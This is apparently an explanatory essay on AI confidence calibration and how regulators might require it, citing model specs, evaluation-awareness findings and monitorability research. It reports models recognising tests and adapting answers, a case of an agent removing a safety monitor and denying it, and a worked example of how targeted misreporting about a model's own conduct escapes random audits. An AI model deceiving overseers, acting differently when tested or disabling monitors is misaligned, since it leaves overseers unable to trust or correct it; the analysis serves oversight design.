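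Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude models should hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and avoid expressing more or less confidence than they have. These are separate goals. A model that believes an answer is 95% likely to be right, and says so, meets the second goal but not the first if such answers are right only 73% of the time. The constitution also treats needless caveats and refusals, which can result from underconfidence, as harmful.

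Both companies' documents describe aims and don't guarantee results. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers introduced, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), tests of how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on these tests, but an overall score doesn't show how often a model is right when it says "I think".

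### Why tested calibration may not carry over to use

A measured calibration figure describes only how the model behaved during the test. OpenAI says models increasingly recognise tests and may then give the answers their evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The finding doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, and it concerns alignment evaluations rather than factual questions. But it is hard to know from such tests what the model would do if it believed the situation was real. A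 model could express uncertainty carefully in a test and then sound certain with customers.

Under the new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task seems to be a simulation or an evaluation. The rule is about actions, so a model could follow it and still state its confidence differently in tests than in real use.

Overseers can reduce the problem by checking a random sample of answers from normal work, including some they would otherwise have accepted. Among 100 answers given with 95% confidence, there should be about 5 errors if the model is calibrated and about 15 if it is right only 85% of the time, a difference overseers would usually notice. The model has less chance to treat these answers differently, because the overseer chooses the sample after the model has answered.

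#### Selective misreporting

Random checks are much less effective when a model misreports only on particular subjects. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers with 99% confidence and 100 of them are wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it also gives false answers to 20 questions about its own conduct, its accuracy falls to 98.8% and its expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.002. That is within any sensible limit on calibration error. A random check of 200 answers would miss all 20 false ones about two-thirds of the time.

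Constantin reports a case from October 2026 in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An overseer can't judge such a denial by the model's record on history or tax questions. People who rely on a model's calibration ordinarily assume that its errors are unintentional and that its stated confidence is consistently related to how often it is right. Neither assumption holds for a model that deliberately misreports.

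To judge a model's conduct, overseers therefore need evidence beyond its own account, such as logs of its actions. Some of that evidence is also becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) describe systems in which one language model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. They report that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

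### What a rule should require

#### Calibration

Calibrated confidence is useful to overseers with very different thresholds, so a regulator doesn't need to know how harmful each user considers a mistake. Calibration also rules out overconfidence and underconfidence. A rule that ignored calibration would leave developers with an incentive to build models that guess, because, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes, guessing can only improve the score.

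A model could meet a simple limit on calibration error with unhelpful confidence figures, as the always-80% model does. A developer could take a model with good discrimination and replace all its confidence figures with its average accuracy. This would improve measured calibration but remove the information about which answers are more likely to be right. A rule would therefore have to cover discrimination as well.

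The rule would also need to specify which cases calibration is measured on. The same Epic sepsis score corresponded to different levels of risk in different hospitals, so a national certificate of calibration would have misled staff in at least some of them.

#### Accuracy alone

An accuracy requirement is easier to understand than a calibration requirement and harder to satisfy with a trick. An overseer who can't check anything needs little besides accuracy, and larger, more accurate language models usually have better confidence estimates. A calibration requirement could keep a strong model off the market over a fault its users could correct. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, had good results with a score that only ranked examinations.

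But that trial sent a roughly fixed share of examinations to a second reader, a protection that an overseer using a confidence threshold doesn't have. An accuracy rule also wouldn't distinguish the overconfident S from the underconfident version that gives its overseer no benefit.

#### The person and the model together

Testing people as they work with the model measures the result the overseer is responsible for. It captures automation bias, ignored confidence figures, and advice that people wrongly reject. The FDA's image-reading studies show that regulators can ask for such tests. Such a test could have revealed that recruiters using an 85%-accurate AI made the right decision only 74% of the time.

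The main objection to such trials is their expense. Detecting an improvement from 85% to 87% correct decisions takes about 4,700 decisions in each group by the usual statistical standards, and more if each person makes many of them. The result is also specific to the people, task and model version tested, and an update can change which errors people should expect. A developer of a general-purpose model can't run a separate trial for every office that might use it.

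Regulators could reserve these trials for products with a fixed use and serious consequences, such as software that reads scans. For general-purpose models, it would be more practical to require developers to publish accuracy at each level of stated confidence, with the number of answers at each level and separate figures for different kinds of work. Organisations using the models would then check a random sample of the answers they had accepted, starting a new sample after each update. Overseers could then see, before relying on a model, whether the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time or only 73%, although developers would not have to improve the calibration.
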